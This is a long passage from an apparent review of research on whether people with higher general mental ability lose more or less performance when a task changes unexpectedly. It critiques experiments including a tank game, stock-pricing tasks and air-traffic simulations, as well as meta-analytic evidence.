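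Three noisy trials are an imperfect measure of how good a player someone was, so controlling for them removes only part of the carry-over. The rest pushes the coefficient for GMA upwards. The true figure is therefore probably a little below .01, so people with higher GMA may lose slightly more than equally good players with lower GMA.

The growth model uses more of the data than the other methods because it accounts for the timing of each score. Averages over three trials combine the loss with the recovery and ignore how fast people were improving. But the model compares each person's scores with their own earlier trend, so it doesn't show whether a less able player with the same record would have lost as much. The negative effect on transition adaptation and the .01 result can both be right.

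### Whether the extra loss could be a statistical artefact

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain why high-GMA players' scores dropped on trial 4, when the map changed. People who do unusually well on one trial have usually had some luck, so they tend to do less well on the next. If Lang had selected the top scorers on trial 3, their scores would probably have dropped on trial 4 even on the old map. But he ranked people by separate ability tests. Luck in a tank battle is unrelated to test scores, so good and bad luck roughly cancel out among high-GMA players on every trial. Regression to the mean would also have shrunk these players' lead during the first three trials, but their lead grew.

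A better objection is that the learning line is straight, while people usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. In *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes*, a more recent task-change experiment, participants' errors fell fastest at the start. The fitted model implies a drop of 0.84 between the first and second measurements and 0.58 between the second and third. A straight line fitted to such scores will predict too much improvement when extended, so everyone will seem to fall short of it.

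This can make fast learners appear to lose more. Here are invented scores for two people on a task that never changes. Each person's improvement halves from one trial to the next:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Straight line's prediction for trial 4 | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 23.3 | 5.8 |
| Slow learner | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 11.7 | 2.9 |

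Neither learner has lost anything, but the fast one seems to lose twice as much as the slow one. If fast learners also had higher GMA, a researcher who used the growth model with straight lines on such data would conclude that people with higher GMA adapt worse.

Lang checked for this by adding quadratic terms, which let the learning curve bend. The effect of GMA on transition adaptation changed only slightly, from −4.06 to −4.01, with a *p*-value of .011. That is reassuring, but three trials before the change are the minimum for estimating a bend. A quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three points, so three trials can't show whether a quadratic was the right kind of curve.

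The absolute coding provides a check that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve after trial 3. If everyone had stopped improving after trial 3, the most extreme slowing possible without scores going down, the abler player in the earlier table would have stayed 14.4 points ahead. On the new map the lead was 7.9 points. Slowing can therefore account for roughly the 0.80 points that come from extending a steeper line, but not for the other 3.26. In the invented example, the fast learner's lead keeps growing from trial 3 to trial 4 and looks like a loss only when compared with the straight line.

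More able players also had more to lose. If a new map makes half of what people have learned useless, those who learned more will lose more points, but it would be misleading to say they adapted worse. Player 1 in the public data, for example, could hardly have lost much.

One way to test this is to express the loss as a share of what each person had gained. By trial 4, the abler player's old trend had risen 21.5 points from the starting level, and the shortfall of 13.0 is 60% of that. The less able player's trend had risen 16.7 points, and the shortfall of 4.9 is 29%. But these shares depend on an imprecise estimate of the GMA effect. If the true effect were −1.2, at the weak end of the confidence interval, the shares would be 47% and 46%. So the results suggest that abler people lost a larger share of their gains, as well as more points, but don't rule out that everyone lost the same share.

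It is less likely that a floor, meaning a score so low that players could not do any worse, limited the weaker players' losses. The less able player in the table scores 1.6 on the new map, but scores can go much lower. Player 1 scored −11 in a single period, which is half a trial.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that the new game was harder. A point on one map may not represent the same difference in skill as a point on another, because many game scores shrink the gaps between players at some levels of difficulty and widen them at others. *Keeping Calm and Carrying On*, for instance, scored a shooting game by dividing a player's kills by the sum of kills, deaths and rank, and multiplying by 100. A player ranked first with 9 deaths would score 50 with 10 kills, 67 with 20 and 75 with 30, so the first ten extra kills add 17 points and the next ten only 8. The tank game had its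 own scoring, but a change in difficulty could still alter the gaps between players. With three opponents firing at once, a skilled player may not be able to outscore an unskilled one by as much.

In that case, the more able players' lead would have shrunk even if they had adapted perfectly. The .01 is also consistent with this possibility, because a map that compressed everyone's scores would shrink any good player's lead by a similar proportion, whatever their GMA. Quadratic terms can't correct for this, because they adjust for the shape of learning on the old map, and the problem is the scale of scores on the new one. This possibility is a good reason to do the research Beier and Oswald called for on a broader range of task difficulties.

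A comparison group that played on the new map, against three opponents, from the first trial could show whether the abler players' lead shrank because the game was harder or because they had switched maps. If the abler players in this group led by about 8 points after the same amount of practice, the smaller lead in Lang's experiment would be due to the harder game, and there would be no need to explain why abler people adapt worse. If they led by 14 points or more, the abler players who switched maps must have lost something by switching.

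## Why abler people might lose less, or more, when a task changes

In the tank game, players with higher general mental ability lost more performance when the map changed, while in LePine's experiments, teams with higher-ability members tended to lose less. Both results could be right, because adapting takes several steps, and ability may help with some of them and hurt with others.

The process model mentioned earlier comes from *A Process Perspective on Adaptive Performance* (Jundt and Shoss, 2023). In this model, people detect a change, diagnose it and work out a new strategy, and their emotions, motivation and circumstances affect how quickly and how well they do this.

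*Adaptability from a Process Perspective* (Jundt, 2009) gives an earlier version, using the example of a remote control that no longer turns on the television. A regular user knows at once that something is wrong, but the cause could be a dead battery, something blocking the signal, or a new television that works differently. Each calls for a different response, and knowing which button to press doesn't help the user tell which it is.

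Stasielowicz links the early steps to the initial loss and the later ones to recovery. Someone who notices a change quickly should lose less, and someone who learns the new method quickly should recover faster. The match is only rough, because a quick person can complete every step within the first block of trials after a change, so part of their recovery is measured as a smaller loss.

Jundt tested the model on 283 students who identified targets on a simulated radar screen. They practised for six three-minute trials, then did six more after the task changed without warning. Some students got more targets, some had to use new information to identify them, and some had to deal first with targets approaching a defensive perimeter. Students who noticed the change, learned the relevant facts about it and altered their strategy tended to perform better, but not consistently across the three groups.

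This is fairly weak evidence for the model. Jundt asked students only at the end whether they had noticed a change, so we can't tell who noticed early and who noticed late. In the group with new information, students who identified more targets correctly scored higher, but this is true almost by definition because the game awarded points for correct identification. In the group with new priorities, dealing with more of the urgent targets did not predict a higher score.

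### Noticing that something is wrong

Abler people may notice a change more easily because they were better at the task before it. Suppose one person usually solves nine problems out of ten and another usually solves six. The task changes, and both solve only five of the next ten. If the task had stayed the same, the first person would have done that badly only about once in 600 sets of ten, so the low score is a clear sign that something has changed. The second person would have solved five or fewer more than a third of the time. Jundt makes the related point that people who know a task well should be able to blame a sudden failure on the task rather than themselves.

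The abler teams in LePine's study gained their advantage while the link was failing only some of the time, which fits the idea that ability helps people respond to early signs of trouble. But he didn't measure when each team noticed the problem.

In *Strategy Adaptivity and Individual Differences*, Schunn and Reder (1998) studied how people respond when a method starts to work less often than it used to. In one experiment, 56 undergraduates had to make a stick of a given length by adding and subtracting sticks of three other lengths. They could start with a stick that was too short and add to it, or with one that was too long and take lengths away. Only one of these methods worked on each problem, and students couldn't calculate which one in advance because they had to judge the lengths by eye.

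Each method worked on half of the first 10 problems. One then worked on 80% of the next 30, and the other on 80% of the last 30. A quarter of the students either failed to move towards the method that had begun to work more often or moved away from it. If everyone had been equally adaptive, chance would have put only 13% in that group. Another quarter shifted their choices by more than 30 percentage points, compared with the 8% expected by chance. The students who failed to adapt weren't rushing, since they took about 5.1 seconds over their first move and the others took 4.6.

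On average, students chose a method about as often as it had worked over the whole session so far, so old successes kept influencing their choices long after the change. Someone who followed this pattern exactly would still choose the old method half the time at the end of the session, even though it had worked on only one in five of the 30 problems since the change. If the old method had worked on 80% of 300 problems before the change, instead of 80% of 30, that person would still choose it about 74% of the time.

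In the stick task, the experimenters controlled how often each method worked. In most tasks, though, abler people succeed more often with whatever method they are using, which gives them more reason to keep it. That could make them slower to switch.

Overconfidence could have the same effect. Vancouver and colleagues reported in 2001 that when people became more confident in how well they were doing, their later performance tended to fall. Confident people may see less need to try hard or to check what they are doing. Someone who has done well for an hour may also dismiss the first few bad results as bad luck, although a longer run of failures will surprise them more than it would someone with a worse record.

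This kind of overconfidence is a better explanation when a change is easy to miss than in the tank game, where nobody could have overlooked a new map and two extra opponents. Confident players might still have put in less effort, but we can't tell from Lang's scores whether they did.

In the stick task, students who could describe the change afterwards were about as likely to have shifted as those who could not (78% against 70%). Among those who did shift, the aware students shifted by 32 points on average and the unaware ones by 16. Awareness may have helped them, or a large shift may have made the change easier to notice. Schunn and Reder did not relate these results to the students' ability.

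### Working out what to do instead

The main argument that ability helps people adapt is the flexibility hypothesis, which goes back to the personnel psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt (1996). People with higher general mental ability (GMA) can process more information at once. A familiar task uses only part of that capacity, so when something unexpected happens they have more left to diagnose it and try alternatives. If this is right, abler people should lose less at first and recover faster.

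Schunn and Reder provide some support in a second experiment, which used an air-traffic simulation. Participants landed planes on two long and two short runways. The long runways were simpler to use, because every plane could land on them and they required fewer keystrokes. But 747s could land only on the long runways, so when many were waiting, it made sense to send other planes to the short ones if the rules allowed it.

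The share of 747s was 25% for the first three ten-minute trials, 5% for the next three and 50% for the last three. Only 30% of participants used the short runways less when there were few 747s and more when there were many. For the second, larger change alone, 75% moved in the right direction.

How much a person's runway choices shifted at that point correlated at 0.69 with their overall score, although choosing a runway was a small part of the task. The shift also correlated at 0.55 with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and at 0.53 with inductive reasoning, the ability to find the rule behind a set of examples. Schunn and Reder suggest that people with good working memory can track recent results and so see a pattern sooner, while good reasoners better understand what the pattern requires.

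They picked those two abilities from 11 tests, so the correlations are probably somewhat too high. But they found a similar result in data collected separately by Phillip Ackerman, one of the simulation's designers. Some people used the short runway less after making an error there, while others carried on as before. A reasoning test was again the best predictor of this difference, out of 22 ability tests, with a correlation of 0.45.

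Choosing well between methods may also be a different skill from performing them well. In an arithmetic experiment that Schunn and Reder reanalysed, 25 people had less than a second to decide whether to recall an answer or calculate it. Those who chose well on one day tended to choose well on the next (a correlation of 0.76), but how well people chose had little relation to how many answers they had learned (correlations of −0.05 on the first day and 0.23 on the second). With only 25 people, a moderate relation could have gone undetected.

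These findings are decent evidence that ability helps people notice a shift and choose between methods they already know. We can infer much less from them about whether ability helps people replace a skill. The air-traffic participants had used both kinds of runway from the start, and the rules stayed the same. They had to change how often they used each kind, but nothing they had learned became useless.

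### Losing skills that no longer apply

Abler people have usually become better at a task by the time it changes, and that skill may make their performance drop more when it does. Huguenard and colleagues argued in 1990 that expertise can be fragile because skilled routines are suited to particular conditions. A beginner with only a general idea of what to do has less to lose when those conditions change.

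Chess is the standard example. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, strong players can remember far more of it than weak players can. When the pieces are in random places, most of that advantage disappears, because the patterns that strong players have learned are no longer there. In 2003, Gobet and Waters found that some of the advantage remains even when both the positions and the mix of pieces are random. So strong players lose more but still do better, much as abler players did in the tank game. The comparison is limited, because recalling a chess position doesn't require adapting, and skill at chess is not the same as GMA.

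When a task changes, an old skill may stop helping. An abler person then has more to lose, but should be no worse off than an equally able beginner and should learn the new version at least as fast as other people. The old skill may instead interfere with the new version. A touch typist who moves to a different keyboard layout will keep hitting the wrong keys, and may type more slowly for a while than someone who has always searched for each letter. If abler people have stronger habits of this kind, they should lose more and may recover more slowly until the habits fade.

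A third argument is that less able people benefit more from earlier practice. Sullivan found in 1964 that people with low test scores gained more than high scorers from practising a similar task. High scorers may be able to work out a new version of a task with little preparation, while low scorers rely on what carries over from the old version.

Suppose an able person would score 60 on the new version of a task without practicing the old one, and a less able person would score 40. Practice on the old version raises these scores to 65 and 55, which cuts the able person's lead from 20 points to 10. If the lead on the old version was 20 points, the able person will seem to have adapted worse, although practice helped both people and neither picked up a bad habit. This argument applies only when the two versions are similar enough for practice on one to help with the other.

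### Dropping the old rules

If old habits make it harder to adapt, people should do better when they let go of them. Niessen and Lang (*Cognitive Control Strategies and Adaptive Performance in a Complex Work Task*, 2020) tested this in two experiments with a version of the same air-traffic simulation, one with 66 working adults and one with 105 students. Participants first learned four rules, including one that planes with call signs beginning with B or K could land only on long runways. After landing 240 planes in the first experiment or 192 in the second, they learned four new rules, including one that these planes now had to land on north–south runways.

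At this point Niessen and Lang told some participants to forget the old rules and others to remember them. In the second experiment, they told a third group only to learn the new rules.

In both experiments, people who had to remember the old rules did worse after the change. In the first, their rule violations per trial of 24 planes rose by about four more than those of people told to forget the rules. (The article's regression table reverses the two groups' labels, but its text and correlations agree that remembering hurt performance.) The groups then improved at about the same rate, so those remembering the old rules never caught up.

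Telling students to forget the old rules worked no better than telling them only to learn the new ones. Students who weren't told to forget didn't report trying any harder to remember the old rules than those who were. People seem to let go of a rule once they know it no longer applies, even if nobody tells them to forget it.

Forgetting the old rules is a disadvantage if they come back, as paper charts did at Ascension. In an unexpected memory test at the end of the first experiment, people told to forget the four old rules recognised 2.2 of them on average, compared with 3.3 for people told to remember them.

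The groups recognised the new rules about equally well, at roughly 3.7 out of four, but the people told to remember the old rules still broke the new ones more often. The old rules may have come to mind at the wrong moment, or keeping eight rules in mind may have left less attention for the planes. A count of violations can't separate these two explanations, because it doesn't show whether someone followed an old rule or just made a slip.

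If the old rules intrude, abler people could suffer more, because they may have learned those rules more thoroughly. But if the problem is the burden on memory, they should suffer less, because they tend to have better working memory. Niessen and Lang didn't measure ability. They also announced the change and taught everyone the new rules, so participants didn't have to notice or diagnose the change.

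A University of Oklahoma thesis used the discontinuous growth model to study cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking, in a task that changed unexpectedly. Flexibility ought to make it easier to drop an old routine, but people with more of it made more errors just after the change. Faster reactions and mental processing predicted a better start and quicker learning before the change, but none of the abilities predicted recovery.

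Perhaps flexible people abandoned the old approach sooner and made errors while they tried new ones. That would make sense if it led to faster recovery, but the thesis found no sign that it did. The result counts somewhat against the flexibility hypothesis, though a short test of mental switching covers much less than GMA, and a single surprising finding could be due to chance.

### Telling the explanations apart

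The explanations make different predictions about how abler people compare with others:

| Explanation | Initial loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Smaller | Faster |
| Old skills stop helping | Larger | No slower |
| Old habits interfere | Larger | Slower until the habits fade |
| Overconfidence | Larger, mainly if the change is easy to miss | Later to start |
| Less able people gain more from earlier practice | Larger by comparison | No clear prediction |

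In the tank game, abler players lost more when the task changed, and their recovery did not detectably differ from that of less able players. These results best fit the idea that old skills stopped helping or that less able players had gained more from earlier practice. They suggest that spare capacity was not the only influence, though it may still have mattered. Abler players could have diagnosed the new situation faster and still lost more because they had more skill to lose.

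Interference from old rules is harder to rule out. Niessen and Lang found that holding on to old rules lowered performance immediately and kept it lower by about the same amount, but did not slow relearning. If abler people hold on to old rules more, the growth model would show a larger loss for them and an ordinary rate of recovery. It would show the same pattern if their old skills had just stopped helping.

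The recovery estimates are also rather crude. Lang had only three trials after the change. Perry (2015), in *The Process of Adaptation*, found that adapting to a change is a distinct process from the routine performance that follows, so a single slope fitted to all the later trials may blend the two. A slow start followed by rapid improvement could look like an average recovery.

Among equally skilled tank players, GMA made almost no difference to how well they did after the change. We would expect this if the loss comes from having more skill, or from the confidence that skill brings. If less able people gained more from earlier practice, they should have done better after the change than equally skilled players with higher GMA. So the evidence leans towards explanations that involve skill, unless the harder map simply narrowed the spread of scores.

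Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by recording the kinds of errors people make. In the air-traffic task, for instance, they could count how often people land a plane on a runway that the old rules required and the new ones forbid. If interference is the explanation, such errors should be common, especially among people who had mastered the old rules.

The comparison group proposed for the tank game, which would play the new version from the start, would also help tell these explanations apart. If old habits interfere, abler people who switch should do worse on their first trial of the new version than equally able beginners. If old skills only stop helping, they should do no worse than those beginners. If less able people gain more from earlier practice, people who switch should do better than beginners, and the gap should be widest among the least able.

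## How the result varies with the change, the goal and earlier changes

Everyone in the tank game faced the same change, once, with the same instructions. Other researchers have varied the kind of change, the goal people worked towards, the number of changes and the amount of warning. In the most detailed of these experiments, on pricing stocks, people with higher GMA lost less when the rules changed, which is the opposite of the tank game result. How much less they lost depended on the goal the experimenter had set them.

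### Three kinds of complexity

In 1986 the management researcher Robert Wood distinguished three kinds of task complexity. Component complexity is the number of different things a person has to do and pieces of information they have to use. Coordinative complexity depends on how these relate to one another, such as the order in which the person must do things or how much each piece of information matters. Dynamic complexity arises when those relationships keep changing.

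If a nurse has to make two new checks before giving a drug, the task's component complexity increases. If the checks stay the same but the nurse now has to do them in a strict order, its coordinative complexity increases. If the right order depends on who is on duty and so changes from shift to shift, the complexity is dynamic.

Jundt used this scheme to design the changes in his radar experiment, none of which was dynamic. The students with more targets (18 per trial instead of 12) had more work of the same kind. Jundt called the switch to new cues for identifying targets a component change, although it replaced the useful cues rather than adding to them. Adding a defensive perimeter was a coordinative change because students lost 100 points for every target that crossed it, so the order in which they dealt with targets began to matter.

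He expected ability to matter least for the students whose only change was having more targets, because they could carry on as before but faster. He measured ability by the students' self-reported college admission test scores. Students with higher scores did slightly better after the change, by 0.03 standard deviations per test point, and this effect did not differ reliably between the three groups. With about 95 students per group, though, the correlation between ability and performance would have had to differ by roughly 0.3 between two groups for the difference to be statistically significant.

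The experiment provides little evidence about loss or recovery, because Jundt analysed only the last of the six trials after the change. Less able students could have lost much more at first and caught up by then. He controlled for each student's score on the last practice trial but, as in the tank game, that removes only part of the carry-over from earlier skill. The remaining carry-over could explain an advantage this small. Ability could also have made little difference to whether students noticed the change, since between 88% and 97% of each group said they had.

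Jundt also tested a prompt meant to encourage metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. About half the students read a short text on planning, monitoring and evaluating their work. Before four of the six later trials, they also answered questions about whether they were doing these things. The prompted students performed no better than the others, and if anything slightly worse. But they were hardly more likely than the others to report being told to plan or monitor (a correlation of 0.05), so the prompt probably changed their thinking very little. All the students also had time to study the manual before each trial and review feedback afterward, which may have encouraged the same habits.

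In *Dynamic performance*, Walkowiak (2020) studied two other features of a task, its consistency and the complexity of the working environment, in separate air-traffic-control experiments with unforeseen changes. Consistency could matter because people form habits more easily when a task keeps following the same pattern. Her experiment on general mental ability (GMA) is about how people acquire a skill at different levels of complexity, so it is more relevant to learning before a change than to loss of performance after one.

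Real changes rarely happen one at a time, as the case that opens her thesis illustrates. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. That night the air-traffic controller was working alone, had an unexpected delayed flight to handle, and was using a fallback radar system without the usual optical collision warning.

### Pricing stocks by rules that change twice

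Howe (2014), in *Fool Me Once, Shame on You; Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, had 261 students estimate the stock prices of 270 invented companies. For each company they saw three scores and had up to 20 seconds to type in a price. The screen also showed the correct prices of the last four companies and how far off the student had been. Howe changed how much each score counted after 90 decisions and again after 180, without telling anyone:

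| | Decisions 1–90 | Decisions 91–180 | Decisions 181–270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 0 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Market share | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Revenue growth | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The first change was mainly coordinative, because revenue growth replaced market share as the most important score. It also added some component complexity, because advertising started to count. Random noise made up about 10% of the variation in prices, so even someone who knew the rule would make errors, and a few bad estimates did not necessarily mean the rule had changed.

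Howe averaged each student's accuracy over blocks of 15 decisions, which gave six averages under each rule. He also rescaled the prices so that a student who typed 100 every time would do equally well under all three rules. In the tank game, the new map was clearly harder than the old one. Rescaling reduces that problem here, but three scores are still harder to weigh than two.

Howe told 80 of the students to do their best. Another 88 had a performance goal of pricing every stock to within $7, which they met 23% of the time. The other 93 had a learning goal of finding seven strategies for pricing stocks.

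He expected abler students to lose more at the first change, as in the tank game, and to cope better with the second. Instead, abler students in the do-your-best group lost less at the first change. Each extra point on the ability test reduced the loss by 0.95 points of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.37. The published coefficients imply that a standard deviation in ability was about four test points. Here are all the effects of GMA converted to that scale, where a positive number means that abler students did better:

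| Effect of one standard deviation of GMA | Do your best | Learning goal | Performance goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the first change | +3.8 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| Recovery, points per block | +1.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| Loss at the second change | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Recovery, points per block | +1.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

In the first two columns, only the 3.8 and the 2.6 are statistically significant. The 3.8 is large compared with the do-your-best group's average loss of 7.6 points at the first change, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 6.8.

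These figures probably overstate how well the more able students adapted. Like Lang, Howe compared people with their own earlier trend, and in this task the less able students were catching up before anything changed. In the do-your-best group, a student one standard deviation above average in GMA led a student one standard deviation below by about 7 points in the first block but only about 2 in the sixth. If both students' learning trends are extended past the change, the gap keeps shrinking. When the less able student doesn't catch up as predicted, the shortfall appears in the model as a loss for that student.

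Howe's coefficients imply that scores fell by these amounts from the last block before the first change to the first block after it:

| | Higher GMA | Lower GMA |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Learning goal | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Performance goal | 3.2 | 3.9 |

In the do-your-best group, the more able students still lost fewer points than the less able ones, but the difference was 3.4 points, not the 7.7 that the published coefficient suggests for two students this far apart in ability. In the learning-goal group, the difference disappears. The faster recovery of more able students in that group mostly disappears too, because both kinds of student regained about the same number of points over the next five blocks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more able people don't always lose more, but weaker evidence that they lose less.

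The stock task and the tank game may have produced different results because people lose more when they have more skill to lose. In the tank game, the abler players' lead was still growing when the map changed. In the stock task, the abler students' lead had nearly gone by the time the rule changed, so they had little extra skill to lose. Other differences between the experiments, including how obvious the change was, could also explain the results.

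Howe also found that more able students were no quicker to recognise each change, and the estimate for the first change suggested they were slightly slower. This counts against the idea that more able people's performance drops less because they notice changes sooner, at least when the feedback is noisy. At any given moment, students with a learning goal were about 36% less likely to recognise the first change than students who were just doing their best. They may have been busy collecting strategies, or may have taken their errors as a normal part of learning.

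### Goals, choking and a second change

Howe's later article, *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task* (2019), centers on choking, which means performing worse than expected. Howe concludes that performance goals cancel the link between general mental ability (GMA) and adaptive performance by helping people with lower GMA and hindering people with higher GMA. When people have a learning goal or are told to do their best, those with higher GMA mostly adapt better.

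Choking could happen because a target on every decision uses up the spare capacity described earlier. People with less spare capacity have less of it to lose, and may benefit from a target that makes it clear when an estimate isn't good enough.

The dissertation's results fit the first half of Howe's conclusion better than the second. Compared with an instruction to do their best, the $7 target reduced the fall for less able students from 6.1 points to 3.9. It increased the fall for more able students only from 2.7 to 3.2, so they choked only slightly. The difference in GMA's effect on the initial loss between the $7 and do-your-best groups also fell just short of statistical significance (*t* = 1.87). GMA had a reliably weaker effect on recovery under the performance goal than under the learning goal (*t* = 2.28), but that effect mostly disappears when the earlier trend is left out.

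The learning goal was also easier than the performance goal. Nearly 60% of the students with the learning goal found enough strategies to meet it, while students with the performance goal met their target less than a quarter of the time. A difference between the groups could therefore be due to the difficulty of the goals rather than their type.

It is unclear whether experiencing one change alters how much ability affects adaptation to the next. The 2019 article reports that, under do-your-best and learning goals, general mental ability (GMA) helped more after a second change than after the first. In the dissertation, GMA had no statistically significant effect in those two groups on either the performance loss after the second change or the recovery from it, and most of the estimated effects were smaller than at the first change. Both works fit a discontinuous growth model to data from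 a stock-pricing exercise and may well use the same students, so the article should not count as independent confirmation.

Scores fell by about 3.8 points on average at the first change and 2.1 at the second. The second change was milder, so the smaller drop may not mean that people had learned to adapt. If the three scores vary independently, prices under the first and second rules correlate at 0.57, and prices under the second and third at 0.79. A student who kept using the previous rule after each change would have been further off after the first change. To test whether people get better at adapting, researchers would need to make the two changes equally severe or swap their order for half the participants.

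### Warning people about a change

If people perform worse after a change because they take time to notice it or work out what it is, telling them about it should help. *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes* reports an online test of this with 300 adults. They scored the potential of companies' shares from 0 to 30, using each company's credit rating and profit, both on a scale from 1 to 4. The hidden rule for the correct score was 4 × *credit rating* + 6 × *profit* − 10 for the first three blocks of 16 judgments and 7 × *credit rating* + 3 × *profit* − 10 for the last three. For example, the correct score for a company with a credit rating of 2 and a profit of 4 dropped from 22 to 16.

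One group was told nothing about the change. A second group was told at the start that a stock market crash could alter the importance of the two indicators. A third group got the same early hint and, right after the third block, a message that the market had changed and the indicators' importance would be different. No group was told the new rule.

The group that got both messages had a smaller initial loss than the group that got neither, by 0.50 points on the error scale (95% interval 0.23 to 0.76). The early hint alone made little difference (0.11 points, interval includes zero). Neither kind of warning detectably changed how fast people relearned, so the group with both messages kept most of its advantage.

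The half-point reduction from the second message was almost a third of the increase in errors after the change. The group without a warning was off by 1.74 points in the block before the change and 3.34 in the first block after it, while people who got both messages went from 1.75 to 2.85. By comparison, someone who had mastered the first rule and kept using it would be off by 3.75 points on average in every block after the change. People who were told that the rule had changed, but not how, still had much to learn about the new rule.

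No group got the later message without the early hint, so the later message may have helped because of its timing or because people needed to be told twice. It may also have saved people time more than it revealed a change they would otherwise have missed. Afterwards, 84% of the group without a warning said they had noticed the change, compared with 86% of the group that got both messages. The other 14% of that group said they had noticed nothing, even though they had read an explicit announcement.

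The experiment did not measure ability, so it can't show who benefits most from a warning. Less able people might gain more if abler people can work out the change for themselves. But a hint that doesn't include the new rule might help abler people more, because people still have to work out the rule. The analysis also left out 71 people who were not already doing very well and whose errors had not fallen during the first three blocks. If they tended to be less able, the results underrepresent the people for whom the question about ability matters most.

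### Experiments that measured ability

A shooter-game experiment, *Keeping Calm and Carrying On*, made a change much like the one in the tank game. In it, 214 students played seven sessions against two computer opponents. Then, without warning, they faced nine tougher opponents on a much larger map with edges they could fall off. In the fitted model, the average score dropped from about 40 to 27 and recovered only to about 31 by the last of the seven remaining sessions.

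Students with admission test scores one standard deviation higher scored about 3.5 points more in the game, after controlling for gender, gaming experience and personality. But the researchers used test scores only as a control and did not estimate whether abler players lost more when the task changed or recovered faster afterwards. Their data could help answer both questions. The data include seven scores on either side of the change, compared with Lang's three, and so would describe each player's learning curve much better.

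The experiments that measured ability therefore provide few direct estimates of its effect on loss and recovery. In this table, "not separated" means that the researchers compared levels of performance without distinguishing the two:

| Experiment | Change | Sample | Ability and initial loss | Ability and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptability to changing task contexts* | Weights of cues, twice | 73 students | Not separated; abler people's lead grew | Not separated |
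| LePine (2005) | Gradual loss of a communication link | 64 teams | Not separated; abler teams tended to lose less accuracy | Not separated |
| Lang and Bliese | New map, more opponents | 184 students and pupils | Abler people lost more (4.06 points per standard deviation) | No clear difference |
| Jundt | More targets, new cues or new priorities | 283 students | Not separated; abler people did slightly better on the sixth trial | Not separated |
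| Howe, do your best | Weights of cues, twice | 80 students | Abler people lost less at the first change (3.8 points); no clear difference at the second | No clear difference |
| Howe, learning goal | Same | 93 students | No clear difference | Faster for abler people after the first change (2.6 points per block), but only relative to their earlier trend |
| Howe, performance goal | Same | 88 students | Close to zero | Close to zero |
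| *Keeping Calm and Carrying On* | New map, more opponents | 214 students | Not tested | Not tested |

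## What pooled studies and workplace studies show

Few experiments estimate how ability affects loss and recovery separately, but many more studies have correlated ability with some measure of adaptation. In 2020, Stasielowicz combined 133 of these correlations from 47 separate samples in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Other researchers have pooled the results for personality, and he has pooled those for people's goals. Stasielowicz later wrote that the average correlation was large enough to matter in all three cases. For ability and goals, its size depended on how researchers had measured adaptation.

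### What the average contains

Chance affects small samples more than large ones, so a meta-analysis gives large samples more weight. A correlation of 0.3 in a sample of 73 people has a standard error of about 0.11, while a correlation of 0.12 in a sample of 739 has one of about 0.04. If both samples were estimating the same true correlation, the larger should count almost nine times as much.

But the true correlation probably differs between tasks or jobs. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the larger sample should count only about twice as much as the smaller one, because even a perfect measurement in one setting would be little help in estimating the correlation in others. The average then describes a typical study, and a new study could easily find a correlation well above or below it. Stasielowicz's samples also supplied nearly three correlations each. Correlations from the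 same people tend to be too high or too low together, so 133 of them contain much less information than 133 separate studies would.

A bigger difficulty is that the studies measured different things. Pelgrim and colleagues note that Stasielowicz used one umbrella term for adaptive performance, adaptability, performance after a change, and adaptive transfer (applying what one has learned to a new version of a task). For each correlation, his data set lists details including the kind of ability test, the kind of participants, and the task and its complexity, but not whether the correlation concerns the initial loss of performance, the recovery, or the level of performance after the change.

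In the tank game described earlier, abler players' performance fell more when the task changed, while in LePine's 2005 study, abler teams' performance tended to fall less. Pooling the correlations between ability and later performance, which were similar in the two experiments (0.32 and 0.36), would hide this difference.

Stasielowicz himself describes average performance after a change as a crude measure of adaptation. A positive pooled correlation still helps an employer choose someone for the new task, but it doesn't show whether more intelligent people's performance drops more or less when the task changes.

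Of the experiments described so far, only Lang and Bliese's and Howe's could contribute to a pooled estimate of how ability affects the initial loss, and their results point in opposite directions.

### Task scores and ratings

Ratings of adaptability and task scores may measure largely different things. In Stasielowicz's stock-pricing experiment, people who rated themselves as better at adapting to new tasks made fewer errors after the rule changed, but the correlation was only −0.17 (95% interval −0.28 to −0.05). Noise in the questionnaire can't account for such a weak link, because correcting for its reliability of 0.82 (1 would mean no random error) strengthens the correlation only to −0.19.

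Ability could be strongly related to performance on a changed task but almost unrelated to people's ratings of their own adaptability. Suppose ability correlates at 0.3 with performance, and performance correlates at 0.17 with the ratings. If ability affects the ratings only through performance, its correlation with them will be 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.05. A study with 200 participants would probably not detect a correlation that small.

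Which traits predict adaptability also depends on who rates it. *Les antécédents de la performance adaptative* (Myre, Longato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of what predicts adaptive performance at work. One of them, from 2013, examined hardiness in the military. Hardiness includes a sense of control over events and commitment to what one is doing. Both predicted how adaptable people rated themselves, but only the sense of control predicted their supervisors' ratings.

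Stasielowicz found that goal orientation, a person's usual reason for making an effort, was more strongly linked to ratings of adaptability than to task scores. People with a learning orientation want to get better at something, while people with a performance orientation want to look competent or avoid looking incompetent. Researchers measure goal orientation by questionnaire, so someone who likes to present themselves favorably may score high on both learning orientation and self-rated adaptability.

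One would expect cognitive ability to predict adaptation in computer simulations better than it predicts supervisors' ratings of adaptability. Cognitive tests and simulations both present unfamiliar problems that a person solves alone under time pressure, while supervisors' ratings also reflect many other things. Individual studies fit this expectation, with coefficients above 0.3 in some experiments and much lower ones for supervisors' ratings.

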